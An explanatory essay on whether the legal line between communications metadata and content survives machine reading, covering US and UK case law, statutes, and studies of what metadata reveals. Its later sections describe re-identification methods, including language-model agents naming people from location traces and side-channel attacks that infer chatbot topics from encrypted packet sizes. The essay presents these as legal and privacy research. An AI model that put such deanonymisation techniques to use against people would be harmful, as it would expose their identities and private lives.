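# Metadata, content and machine reading: whether the legal line between them survives

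## What is the line between metadata and content, and why was it drawn?

Surveillance law distinguishes the content of a communication from its metadata. Content is the substance or meaning, such as the words of a call, letter or message. Metadata is data about the communication, such as who contacted whom, when, from where and for how long. Police in the United States have long needed a much stronger justification to obtain content than to obtain metadata. Courts and legislators developed this rule for letters and telephones, when only a person could understand what somebody had written or said.

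Suppose a woman phones a clinic at ten past nine, talks for six minutes and then emails her sister about it. The call's metadata is the two phone numbers, the time, the duration and, if she used a mobile phone, the cell tower that handled the call. Its content is what she and the receptionist said. The email's metadata is the two addresses, the time, the size of the message and the network addresses of the machines that handled it. Its content is the body, any attachment and, on the usual view, the subject line, although the subject line travels in the same block of text as the addresses. The division is fairly clear for ordinary calls and emails, but some items are harder to classify, especially web addresses. Lawyers also call metadata "envelope" information, and the legal rule began with the envelopes of posted letters.

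### From the sealed letter to the dialled number

In *Ex parte Jackson* (1878), the Supreme Court considered the case of a man fined $100 for mailing a lottery circular in an envelope, after Congress had banned such circulars from the post. The Court accepted that Congress may decide what the post carries, but held that officials needed the same kind of warrant to open a sealed letter as to search papers in a private home. The protection did not extend to a letter's "outward form and weight", which postal staff can hardly avoid noticing. Nor did it cover newspapers and pamphlets, which contain words just as letters do, but which senders had "purposely left in a condition to be examined". Protection therefore depended more on whether mail was sealed than on whether it carried a message.

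The warrant requirement comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". "Search" is a legal term here, and the Amendment sets no limit on a government act that is neither a search nor a seizure. To conduct a search, police normally need a warrant, which is written permission from a judge or magistrate independent of the investigation. The magistrate may grant it only on probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonable to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must also state what officers may look for and where, a requirement called particularity, so that they cannot search through anybody's papers at will. Most of the dispute over metadata is about whether collecting it is a search.

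Early cases answered that question by asking whether officers had physically intruded on private property, a test that suited houses and envelopes better than telephone wires. The Supreme Court dropped the trespass requirement in *Katz v. United States* (1967). Government agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded 18 minutes of Katz's calls without entering it. The Court still found that this was a search, because a caller may assume that the world will not hear the words spoken into the mouthpiece. Justice Harlan's separate opinion supplied the two-part test that courts still apply, which asks whether the person actually expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable. A majority reaffirmed this approach in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone location records, over Justice Gorsuch's call to return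 to property rights alone.

United States v. Miller (1976) limited Katz. The Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques and deposit slips that his bank kept. He had voluntarily given the information to the bank, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and so took the risk that the bank would pass it to the government. It made no difference that he had shared it for a limited purpose and trusted the bank. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, depends on who received the information rather than on whether it is metadata, and it covered the cheques even though they were documents, not data about documents.

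Three years later the Court applied the doctrine to the telephone. In March 1976 a man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore, and she began to get threatening and obscene calls from someone who said he was the robber. During one call he told her to step on to her porch, where she saw the 1975 Monte Carlo she had noticed near the robbery drive slowly past. Police spotted the car in her neighbourhood and traced its number plate to Michael Lee Smith. At their request, and without a warrant, the telephone company installed a pen register at its central offices to record the numbers dialled from Smith's home. That day it recorded a call to McDonough. Police used this and other evidence to get a warrant to search the house, where they found a phone book with the page for her number turned down.

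In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that using the pen register had not been a search. Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, began with the device's limits. It recorded the digits Smith dialed, but it picked up no sound and did not show who was speaking or whether the call went through. Blackmun thought Smith's claim to privacy in the digits failed both parts of the Katz test. Subscribers know that they pass numbers to the phone company, since its equipment connects their calls and their monthly bills list the long-distance ones. Even if Smith did expect secrecy, he had "assumed the risk" that the company would tell the police, as Miller had with his bank.

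Smith replied that automation made his case different. He conceded that he could have claimed no privacy in a number he gave to a human operator. But he said that an automatic exchange records only what its owner programs it to record, and that telephone companies usually kept no record of local calls like his. Blackmun answered that the switching equipment was simply the modern counterpart of the operator, and that constitutional protection should not depend on a company's billing practices.

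Justice Stewart, in dissent, pointed out that the telephone company also carries the conversation and can record or overhear it. Katz protects the conversation regardless, so the company's access cannot explain why the number goes unprotected. Stewart also wrote that the numbers "are not without 'content'", because a list of everyone a person has called could reveal "the most intimate details of a person's life". Justice Marshall objected to the idea of assumed risk because taking a risk implies a choice, and people who need a telephone have none. He added that, by the same reasoning, the government could abolish the privacy of the mail merely by announcing that it would read random letters.

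Stewart's argument about the equipment is hard to answer on the majority's terms. If handing something to the telephone company were enough to forfeit privacy, Katz would have lost too. The cases differ only in that a pen register collects no content, and Blackmun said little about why that should matter so much.

### The statutory tiers

Congress supplemented these decisions with a wiretap statute in 1968, the year after Katz, and with laws on stored communications and pen registers in 1986. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the 1986 provisions on stored data protect some information that the Fourth Amendment's third-party doctrine would otherwise leave unprotected.

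The U.S. Code sets the rules for wiretaps in *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, for stored messages and customer records in *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, and for pen registers in *Application for an order for a pen register* and the section after it.

| Instrument | What it yields | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
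| Wiretap order | Content of calls and messages as they happen, for up to 30 days at a time | Probable cause that a person is committing a listed offence and that the tap will capture communications about it; other methods have failed, look unlikely to work or are too dangerous |
| Search warrant | Stored content, such as emails on a provider's servers, and any other customer records | Probable cause, with a particular description of what officers seek |
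| Court order on "specific and articulable facts" | Customer records other than content; on the statute's wording, also emails more than 180 days old | Facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the material is relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation |
| Subpoena | Name, address, call records, session times, network address, means of payment; on the statute's wording, also emails more than 180 days old | No advance showing to a judge; the subpoena needs a legal basis, such as a grand jury's powers |
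| Pen register order | Numbers and addresses contacted, as it happens, for up to 60 days | A government lawyer or officer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation |

The order in the top row requires more than an ordinary search warrant does. Prosecutors must explain in detail why other techniques are inadequate. The Justice Department's *Electronic Surveillance Title III Affidavits*, part of a manual for prosecutors, describes this requirement as a way to keep highly intrusive methods from being used where they are not needed. For the order in the bottom row, the judge has almost nothing to decide, because the court "shall" issue it once the government has certified relevance. Both orders can apply to the same telephone line on the same day.

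### Email in a provider's hands

The 180-day rule in the table is hard to reconcile with *Ex parte Jackson*, since it would allow officials to read an old email on a weaker showing than they would need to open a letter. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, addressed this conflict in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). Steven Warshak ran a company that sold Enzyte, a herbal supplement for male sexual performance, and investigators suspected him of defrauding its customers on a large scale. In October 2004 they asked his email provider, NuVox, to keep copies of all his future messages, which it would otherwise have deleted once he downloaded them. They then obtained about 27,000 emails with a subpoena and a court order, and Warshak did not learn of either until May 2006.

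Read broadly, Miller would have defeated Warshak's claim, because he had let NuVox hold his messages. The Sixth Circuit instead compared NuVox to a post office or a telephone company. A letter stays private even though any of the mail carriers who handle it could open it. NuVox's contract did allow it some access to customers' information to run and protect its service, but telephone companies had similar rights when the Supreme Court decided Katz, and hotel guests keep their privacy even though maids enter their rooms. The court distinguished Miller first because that case concerned simple business records, whereas emails may contain confidential communications of any kind. Second, the bank in Miller had received the customer's information in order to use it, while NuVox was an intermediary carrying messages to somebody else.

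The court held that the government needs a warrant for the contents of email and that the statute is unconstitutional so far as it allows otherwise. The emails could still be used as evidence against Warshak because the agents had relied on the statute in good faith. The judges left open the possibility that a provider could defeat its customers' expectation of privacy by announcing that it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" their mail. The ruling binds courts in only four states. In 2026 the Supreme Court suggested a similar view when it listed emails among the things that a user reasonably regards as his own even on Google's servers, but this was a passing comparison in a case about location data, not a holding on email.

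Warshak's distinction between a recipient and an intermediary is hard to apply to newer services. When a person types a question into a chatbot, the company's own system replies, so the company is not passing the message to anyone else. The Congressional Research Service reported in May 2026, before the Chatrie decision, that federal courts had apparently not yet decided whether users keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories.

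### Three reasons for the line

These cases and statutes rest on three justifications, which courts often treat as one: the carrier has to see the envelope, the envelope reveals less than the letter, and reading letters takes work.

The argument from the carrier is weakest when it relies only on what the company *could* see, because that would remove protection from calls and emails too. A better version relies on what the company needs to know to do its job. A postman needs the address and an exchange needs the number, but neither has to understand the message. This version is consistent with Jackson, Katz, Smith and Warshak, and it answers Stewart's objection about shared equipment. It doesn't answer Marshall's objection that telling a company something for one purpose is not the same as telling the police. It also weakens as providers start to process the body of a message themselves,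 for instance to filter spam.

The factual claim that the envelope reveals less was plausible for the pen register of the 1970s, which recorded the digits dialed but not whether anyone had picked up. It is much less plausible for the accumulated records of a person's calls, which were what worried Stewart. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Court declined to extend Smith to a week of phone location records.

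Of the reasons for the line, courts mention labour least often, but the wiretap statute presumes that monitoring takes human work. Investigators must minimize the interception of conversations outside the order, which in practice has meant that a person listens and decides when to stop. If the speakers use a code or a foreign language and no expert is available, the statute allows minimization to wait until one is. In 1986 Congress also let agencies hire contractors to do the monitoring. Call records took far less work because they were already lists that a computer could sort.

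The difficulty and expense of surveillance have some legal weight. In Chatrie the Supreme Court repeated Justice Alito's observation that following a suspect for long periods used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", and it treated that difficulty as part of what people could reasonably expect. The same reasoning applies to private messages, because an agency holding a million of them could once have read only a few, whatever the law allowed. A language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict which words come next. The same training enables it to summarize, translate, sort and answer questions about new messages, work that used to require a human reader.

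## What counts as content online, and does a machine's summary count?

Congress defined content and routing data in separate statutes, both written before software could paraphrase a message. For wiretaps, the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines "contents" to include "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning of that communication". For pen registers, the U.S. Code's *Pen Registers and Trap and Trace Devices* (2024) covers "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", but says this information "shall not include the contents of any communication".

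The wiretap definition of "contents" is wider than the everyday sense of the word. It covers information *concerning* the meaning of a communication, even if nobody copies the words. An eavesdropper who knowingly passes on the gist of an illegally tapped call has disclosed its contents, which is a crime under the same statute.

The definition used to be even wider. From 1968 to 1986 it also included "the identity of the parties to such communication or the existence" of it, so the fact that two people had spoken counted as content. This did little to protect telephone records, because the Act then covered only listening with a device. Congress deleted the phrase in 1986, when it extended the Act to email. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which governs surveillance of foreign powers and their agents, still has the old wording, as *Electronic Surveillance*, a U.S. Department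 of Justice note for prosecutors, points out. The identity of an email's recipient is therefore "contents" under FISA but only a record under another federal statute.

Until 2001 the pen register law covered only numbers dialled or otherwise sent on a telephone line. Congress replaced this with the present wording in the Patriot Act, weeks after the September 11 attacks, and added the condition about contents. On the internet, a good deal of information is both routing information and content. Congress may have thought that the two never overlap and added the condition only for emphasis, or it may have accepted that some information is both and meant to keep that part out of reach of a pen register order.

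### Addresses, web pages and extra digits

The addresses on an email are the easiest case. In May 2001 investigators got a court's permission to monitor the internet account of Dennis Alba, who was later convicted of running a huge Ecstasy laboratory. They installed a "mirror port", which copies traffic as it passes, at his provider's facility in San Diego. They collected the to and from addresses of his emails, the IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet) of the websites he visited, and the total volume of data he sent and received. In *United States v. Forrester* (2008) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that none of this was a search, because Alba should have known that his provider used the addresses to direct traffic, as a telephone exchange uses phone numbers. The judges conceded that an address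 can hint at content, but said that a phone number can too, since anyone who rings a gun shop is probably asking about guns. They did not think an educated guess about content was enough to make the address itself content.

They were more cautious about full web addresses, or URLs. An IP address shows that somebody visited the *New York Times* website, whereas a URL shows which article that person opened. They wrote that capturing URLs "might be more constitutionally problematic".

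An email's subject line appears beside the addresses, but mail servers don't need it to deliver the message, and people write it for the recipient to read. The British government's *Interception of communications code of practice (accessible)* (2025), which guides agencies that intercept messages, lists both the subject line and the body as content. An item's position in a message therefore does little to determine whether it counts as content.

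Appeals courts disagreed about whether URLs are content. In the Ninth Circuit's *Nancy Graf v. Zynga Game Network, Inc* (2014), Facebook users complained that when they clicked on an advertisement or a game, their browsers sent the new site their Facebook ID and the address of the page they had come from, in a line called the referer header (misspelled in the technical standard). The judges consulted a 1981 dictionary and concluded that "contents" means the message a person intends to convey, not record information about the message's characteristics, such as its origin, length and time. They treated the Facebook ID as a name and the page's URL as an address, so neither was content. An advertiser could use the ID to look up the user's profile, but this did not matter because the statute allows companies to disclose customers' names. The judges added that a URL containing a user's search terms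 might be different.

The Third Circuit's *In re Google Inc. Cookie Placement Privacy Litig* (2015) went further. Internet users had sued Google and several advertising companies for tracking the pages they visited, and the trial judge had dismissed the wiretap claim because a URL only identifies a location. The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, held that at least some URLs are content. It relied partly on a declassified 2010 opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises national security surveillance, mostly in secret. That court had concluded that routing information and content can overlap. A search phrase, for example, appears in the URL after the first slash, where it both helps to fetch the page and reveals what the user wanted to know. The House committee that reported on the 2001 amendment had also written that pen register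 orders could not collect search terms, or even the name of a requested article. The users lost anyway, because the court found that the advertising companies were themselves parties to the transmissions. (The opinion at first announced the opposite result, and the Third Circuit corrected it two days later.)

Telephones had already raised the same problem. After a call connects, the caller can press more keys, producing what lawyers call post-cut-through digits. In 2000 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., noted that these can convey bank account numbers, voicemail passwords, prescription numbers and messages to pagers. But a caller with a prepaid phone card also keys in the real destination number after reaching the card company, and those digits are ordinary routing information. A pen register records both kinds. Federal judges in Texas and New York refused to let pen register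 orders cover post-cut-through digits, and the New York judge held that collecting all of them would violate the Fourth Amendment.

### The functional test

The Third Circuit explained that addresses, phone numbers and URLs are routing information "only when they are performing such a function", and that they are content when they form part of what one party tells another. It borrowed an example from a treatise on criminal procedure. If A writes to B asking him to deliver a package to C at a certain address, C's address is content in the letter and becomes addressing information once B writes it on the package.

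Suppose a woman searches a library's website for books on bankruptcy. Her computer uses the site's name to find the right machine, so the name is routing. The rest of the URL, including the word "bankruptcy", goes to the library's server to specify what she wants, so it is content. Now suppose the library has hired another firm to handle its web traffic, and that firm's software reads the whole URL to decide which of its machines should reply. The word "bankruptcy" is then routing for the firm, though it is still content for the library.

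This differs from asking how much an item reveals, which is how most earlier authorities had approached URLs, as the Third Circuit noticed. The two approaches usually agree, but they diverge on the facts of *Zynga*. The page address in a referer header routes nothing, and a user can set her browser not to send it, so on a functional view it is hard to see it as an address. Yet it is not a message that any user meant to send, either. On the Ninth Circuit's reading, information that is neither routing information nor an intended message falls under neither statutory definition.

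### Does the distinction survive the internet's design?

Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work the Third Circuit quoted, thinks the distinction can handle all this. When the first version of *Forrester* appeared, he wrote in a 2007 Volokh Conspiracy post, *No Fourth Amendment Protection in E-Mail Addresses, IP Addresses, Ninth Circuit Holds*, that commentators and Congress had long assumed what the court held. His main worry was that the judges did not seem to explain how the surveillance had worked.

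Kerr gave a fuller defence in 2010, in *Applying the Fourth Amendment to the Internet*. Offline, he argued, the law depends on the difference between inside and outside. Police may watch a man walk to a friend's house, but they need a warrant to follow him in. That distinction does not work on a network, where everything is inside somebody's machine, so Kerr proposes using the line between content and non-content instead. Addressing data corresponds roughly to what an officer could see from the street, and content to what happens indoors. He accepts that URLs are the hardest case and that the line is "not abstract but contextual", though needing facts to apply it does not stop it from being a rule.

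Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, called *Forrester* a dangerous opinion in *Pen Registers and the Internet* (2007) because he thought the judges had ignored how the internet differs from the phone network. He developed the objection with Matt Blaze, Susan Landau and Stephanie Pell in *It's Too Complicated* (2016). Engineers build internet software in layers. Each layer takes what it receives from the one above, adds its own addresses, and treats the rest as data to carry. For example, the sender's mail provider needs the recipient's email address to deliver a message. The company that carries the message between two providers needs only the IP addresses, so it treats the recipient's email address as data to carry, like the body. Whether the same data counts as addressing information or content therefore depends on where in the network the investigator looks. *It's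 Too Complicated* concludes that the distinction has eroded to the point of collapse, and that the third-party doctrine has collapsed with it.

The two sides agree about most of the engineering but disagree about whether a line between metadata and content is still usable if it moves with context. Kerr's view seems right for a single order served on a named company, since a judge can ask what that company does with the data. It looks much weaker once an agency has pooled data from many points in the network and nobody has recorded where each item came from. The functional test also has a limit that matters more for machine reading. It depends on the role that information played in a communication, and a summary written afterwards had no role in it.

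### One email, five outputs

Suppose the woman who phoned the clinic now emails her sister, with the subject line "Thursday". She writes: "They can see me on 14 May at three. It's Dr Osei again. I'm frightened it has come back, and I haven't told Martin." Somebody else runs the email through a language model and asks for five kinds of derived data. The table compares each with the American definition of contents and with secondary data, a British category of facts that agencies may extract from a message without treating them as content. Whether running the model is itself a search is a separate question.

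| Output | What the model returns | Contents in US law? | Secondary data in UK law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | "Has an appointment on 14 May, fears a relapse, has not told Martin" | Yes | No |
| Topic label | "Health" | Yes, if the model read the body | Probably not |
| Names and dates | Dr Osei; Martin; 14 May, 3 pm | Yes | Probably |
| Embedding | A list of perhaps a thousand numbers | Probably | Unclear |
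| Sentiment score | −0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1 | Probably, but open to argument | No |

The machine's summary clearly counts as content in American law, because the definition has never required the writer's own words. The investigator could not avoid the definition by arguing that the model had added something. The woman did not write "relapse", but the word is still information about what she meant, and would be even if the model had misunderstood her.

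The topic label reveals much less, but the search-engine cases suggest that it is content too. A federal judge in Massachusetts reasoned in 2005 that a search phrase reveals "substance" and "meaning" because it shows that the user wants information on a particular topic. If the topic of a search is content, the topic of an email should be as well. But a program could produce the same label without reading any content. If it saw only that the woman had rung a clinic, it could file the call under "health", and by the reasoning of *Forrester* that label is a guess from unprotected addressing information. An agency's database could then hold two identical labels, only one of which is content, and the agency could tell them apart only if it had a record of what the model had read.

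The names and dates come from the body, so they are content under the functional test. The treatise that the Third Circuit used makes nearly the same point about a list of email addresses sent as an attachment. The list is content, even though each item on it is an address.

An embedding is a list of numbers that software computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search engines use embeddings to find documents on a subject even when the words differ. Being unreadable to a person doesn't take an embedding outside the definition of contents, since an encrypted letter is also unreadable and still has contents. The original text can also sometimes be recovered. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, a 2023 paper by John Morris, Volodymyr Kuleshov and colleagues, reported exact recovery of 92 per cent of 32-token passages (about two dozen words each)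 from their embeddings. Even without recovering the text, an analyst could compare an email's embedding with that of the phrase "cancer diagnosis" to see how close they are.

The Ninth Circuit's reading of "contents" could matter for the sentiment score. If contents are the intended message, a government lawyer could argue that the woman meant to tell her sister about an appointment, not to send a measurement of her mood. The argument is weak in this example because she wrote that she was frightened. It is stronger when a model infers distress from word choice in a message that never mentions feelings. But the record information that the Ninth Circuit excluded was the kind a system generates while sending a message, such as its time and length, and no mail system needs a mood score to deliver an email. The statute's phrase "any information concerning" the meaning seems to cover the score.

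No court appears to have decided whether a machine's summary or transcript is content in its own right. In February 2025, in *Ambriz v. Google*, a federal judge in California allowed a suit to go ahead over Google software that transcribes and analyses customer-service calls. The ruling depended on whether Google counted as an outside listener under California's wiretap law, and did not address whether the transcripts were content.

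### Summaries that a company makes

The statute on stored communications comes closer than the wiretap law to dealing with machine-made text. It restricts when companies that store or process data for customers may disclose the contents of communications received from a customer or "created by means of computer processing of communications" received from a customer. Congress wrote this in 1986, when businesses sent data to outside firms for processing, but the words fit a summary that an email provider's software writes for a customer. They fit less well when the software summarizes incoming mail, because someone other than the customer sent it. The protection also applies only if the company has no permission to read the material for purposes other than storage and processing, and many companies take such permission in their terms of service.

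A chatbot's replies have a stronger claim to being content. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026), a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, argues that a user's prompts and the model's replies are both contents of electronic communications. Courts have accepted for more than twenty years that a person who visits a website is communicating electronically, even though a computer is at the other end. Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, one of Bellovin's co-authors, had already concluded from the legislative history that prompts are contents.

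Investigators seem to agree, or at least to be cautious. An agent of Homeland Security Investigations cited the stored communications statute when he applied for a warrant to OpenAI, and the FBI used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Pfefferkorn admits that the first agent may have copied his usual template. If Pfefferkorn is right, and the woman's sister pastes the email into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the summary is content because it is the chatbot's reply to the sister, whatever its relation to the original email.

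The American definition of contents is least secure when the output describes a person rather than a particular message, because contents must concern the meaning of "that communication". If a provider runs a model over five years of a customer's mail and stores the line "probably seriously ill" in her account, a prosecutor could call this "a record or other information pertaining to a subscriber", which police can get with a court order but without a warrant. The customer could reply that the same provision excludes contents, and that the line only restates what she told her sister and her doctor. That reply would be good if the line came from three emails, but it is harder to make if the model drew on ten thousand messages, none of which mentions an illness.

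### The British middle category

The United Kingdom's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* deals with part of this problem by defining content as any element of a communication, or data attached to it or logically associated with it, that reveals "anything of what might reasonably be considered to be the meaning". The definition excludes meaning that arises from the mere fact of the communication or from data about its transmission. It also excludes "systems data", which is data that helps a service or system to function. The code of practice gives IP addresses, email addresses and usernames as examples, and tells officials to decide first whether an item is systems data, since systems data is not content, whatever it reveals.

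British law avoids the difficulty about layers. Under the code, the same elements remain content "irrespective of which operator is carrying the communication", so an email address keeps one status from sender to recipient. But British law also resolves overlaps in the government's favour. Information that both routes a message and reveals its meaning is systems data in Britain, whereas in the United States, on the better reading, a pen register may not collect it.

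Secondary data goes further because it includes facts from inside the message. For bulk warrants, section 137 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* defines it as systems data together with some "identifying data". Under the Act's general definitions, identifying data is anything that may help identify a person, device, event or location, including the type and time of an event. It becomes secondary data if it is "capable of being logically separated from the remainder of the communication" and would then reveal nothing of the meaning. The *Interception of communications code of practice 2022 (accessible)* (2022) gave three examples: the location of a meeting in a calendar appointment, the time and place of a photograph, and the email addresses in a webpage's contact links. An American court applying the functional test would probably call at least the first of these content, since it is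 part of what one person tells another. The 2025 code no longer lists the examples in its chapter of definitions.

The classification affects what an agency may do under a warrant. A warrant may authorise an agency to obtain secondary data alone, and the agency may then intercept content as far as necessary to get it. Bulk warrants are aimed at communications that people outside the British Islands send or receive. An analyst needs a further warrant to select intercepted content by reference to somebody known to be in the British Islands, but not to select secondary data that way.

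Of the five outputs, the names and dates fit this category best. "Dr Osei" and "14 May, 3 pm" identify a person and the time of an event, and once separated from the email they look like a diary entry. If Dr Osei treats only cancer patients, the entry reveals much more, and the Act does not specify how much outside knowledge to assume. The summary plainly reveals meaning. "Health" might pass as the type of an event, but even one word reveals something of what the woman wrote. The sentiment score does not qualify because it doesn't identify a person or thing. An embedding might help to identify an author by her style, but it is hard to say whether numbers that only a computer can interpret "reveal" anything.

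Much depends on what "capable of being logically separated" means. In a calendar entry, the location has its own field, and a simple program can copy it out. In a chatty email, the same fact may be spread over several sentences. A language model can still extract it, and the Act does not specify the means of separation. On a literal reading, then, better software moves more of the text of ordinary messages into secondary data without any vote in Parliament. A narrower reading would confine the phrase to data that already has its own place in a message's format. The examples in the 2022 code all fit the narrower reading, but the wording of section 137 does not require it.

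## How much does metadata reveal on its own?

The judges in *Smith v. Maryland* had no measurements to test the assumption that metadata reveals less than content. Researchers began to produce them after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, leaked documents about the agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. President Obama stressed at the time that the agency was "not looking at content".

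### Telephone records

Three Stanford researchers, Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell, wrote an Android app called MetaPhone that sent volunteers' call and text logs to a server. It collected the numbers at both ends, the time, the direction, the duration of each call and the length of each text, but no words or sound. They published their final results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2016. *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata* (Akpan, 2016) reports that 823 adults supplied records of 251,788 calls and 1,234,231 texts over eight months, involving 62,229 different numbers.

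The researchers first tried to identify the person or business behind each number. Automatically matching 30,000 numbers against Facebook, Yelp and Google Places identified 32 per cent. With a $19.95 public records service and 70 minutes of Google searches, they identified 82 per cent, evidently of a much smaller sample. Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2013), an early post about the project, describes a similar test in which the researchers searched for 100 numbers by hand and named 60 of them in under an hour. Police who can demand subscriber records from telephone companies would not need to do these searches.

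Once the researchers knew which numbers belonged to organisations, they could sort the calls by subject. In a later post, also called *MetaPhone*, Mutchler (2014) gave interim figures for the first 546 participants. At least once, 57 per cent had been in contact with a health service, 10 per cent with a legal service, 8 per cent with a mental health or family service and 1 per cent with a cancer specialist.

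Patterns of calls revealed more. One participant contacted several neurology practices, a specialist pharmacy and a hotline for a drug used only to treat relapsing multiple sclerosis. Another spoke at length with cardiologists and made short calls to a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. A third often called a shop specialising in AR semiautomatic rifles, and also called a manufacturer's customer service line. A fourth contacted a home improvement store, locksmiths, a hydroponics dealer and a head shop within three weeks, suggesting that they were growing cannabis. The fifth had a long early-morning call with her sister, called Planned Parenthood several times two days later, and called again over the following month.

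The researchers confirmed the heart condition and the rifle from public sources. They did not check the other three inferences because they thought the subjects were too sensitive to ask about. So the project's best-known findings have no error rate. Nobody counted how many equally suggestive patterns had another explanation, such as calls made on behalf of a parent.

The researchers could check their inferences about two facts against Facebook profiles. They guessed a person's religion from the religious organisation they called most, and were right for 11 of 15 people. They also identified people's romantic partners with 80 per cent accuracy from the volume of calls and 76 per cent from the frequency of texts. In the 2016 paper, *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, they called their dataset small and unrepresentative and their machine learning "relatively rudimentary".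 The volunteers had also agreed to share their logs, and people with more to hide may have been less willing. The study is good evidence that simple methods can expose private facts, but a poor guide to how often they would do so across a whole population.

Researchers also used the participants' logs to estimate how many people one investigation could reach. NSA rules at the time let analysts examine the records of everyone within two "hops" of a suspect, meaning the suspect's contacts and their contacts. Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) gives an estimate of roughly 25,000 people for a single starting phone number. Under the previous limit of three hops, the estimate was about 20 million.

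### Location records

Pseudonyms protect people less well in location records, because few people follow the same route through a week. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues measured this in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), using mobile phone records of 1.5 million people. They picked a few random points, each a place and a time, from a person's record and checked whether anybody else's record contained the same points. Four points were enough to single out 95 per cent of people.

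Critics replied that the result would not hold for a whole country, where more people share any given set of places and times. Khaled El Emam estimated that four points would single out only about 1 per cent of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this on three months of records covering a million people, with locations accurate to about a square kilometre and times to the hour. El Emam's method assumes that everyone in the dataset is either unique or identical to exactly one other person. When Farzanehfar and colleagues applied it to a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30 per cent of the full million, but the actual figure was about 70 per cent.

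Researchers estimated with a statistical model that four location points would single out 93 per cent of people in a dataset of 60 million, roughly the population of Italy. They also proved a lower bound of 22 per cent, which requires fewer assumptions but still treats different people's movements as independent. Families break that assumption, but the effect should be small in a dataset of millions. The 93 per cent is an extrapolation, but even 22 per cent would be far too high to call the data anonymous.

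An analyst who finds that only one phone visited four places still has to learn from another source whose phone it is, perhaps from a dated photograph on social media or by watching the person. In 2007 John Krumm tried to name 172 drivers from two weeks of their GPS traces. He inferred where each driver lived and looked up the address in a free online directory, but named only about 5 per cent of them.

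Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, repeated the exercise with language model agents, which can search the web and choose what to look up next. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of GPS data for each, centred on the volunteer's real home and workplace. The agents treated the place where the phone spent most nights as the home, converted it to an address, and checked a federal register to see whether the building housed one household or many. They then searched directories and company websites for a resident who also worked at the second location. The researchers instructed the agents to stop if the evidence at any stage was too weak.

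The agents returned 19 names, of which 18 were right. Thees and colleagues had searched the web themselves and judged that 25 of the 43 people could be identified from public sources, so the agents correctly named 72 per cent of those 25 and 42 per cent of all 43. They narrowed two more people down to the right household. Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes without supervision. At that rate, trying to identify the user of every phone in a town of 20,000 would cost about $45,000.

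The simulated traces were less noisy than real ones, which made the task easier. But their leisure stops were decoys, which made it harder, because real leisure visits could be matched with club memberships. Switzerland's building register also helped, and some countries have no equivalent. Thees and colleagues ran each case once and did not time a human analyst on the same traces, so they could not measure how much labour the agents saved. The rate of wrong names was low partly because the agents were told to stop when in doubt, and a careless user could remove that instruction.

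### Encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words of a message but not when it travelled or how large it was. Drawing conclusions from these features is called traffic analysis. For example, a web page consists of particular files that arrive in a particular order, so an observer who has recorded visits to many pages can often recognise another visit to one of them. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) reports 91 to 95 per cent accuracy for this technique in closed tests, where the observer has a fixed list of candidate sites.

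An eavesdropper can sometimes use the metadata of an encrypted chatbot reply to reconstruct something close to its content. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. The encryption that protects web traffic adds a constant amount to the size of the data, so a longer token makes a larger packet. An internet provider, a government with access to the network or somebody on the same café wifi can record the sizes of the packets and the gaps between them. In 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues used the sizes to work out the length of each token, then had a second language model write plausible sentences that fitted those lengths.

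In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to recover only the topic of a chat. The two Microsoft researchers used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and put each to 28 commercial models up to 100 times. They mixed these chats with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. Then they trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering chats from packet sizes and timing alone, and tested them on phrasings absent from the training data. A classifier scored 100 per cent if it ranked every money-laundering chat above every other chat. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored over 98 per cent. The scores were 82 to 84 per cent for Google's Gemini models, which send many tokens together, and 71 to 78 per cent for Amazon's Nova models.

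A real eavesdropper would be looking for a rare topic in mostly ordinary traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated chats for each target chat. For 17 models, they projected that a classifier could catch 5 to 20 per cent of the target chats with no false alarms.

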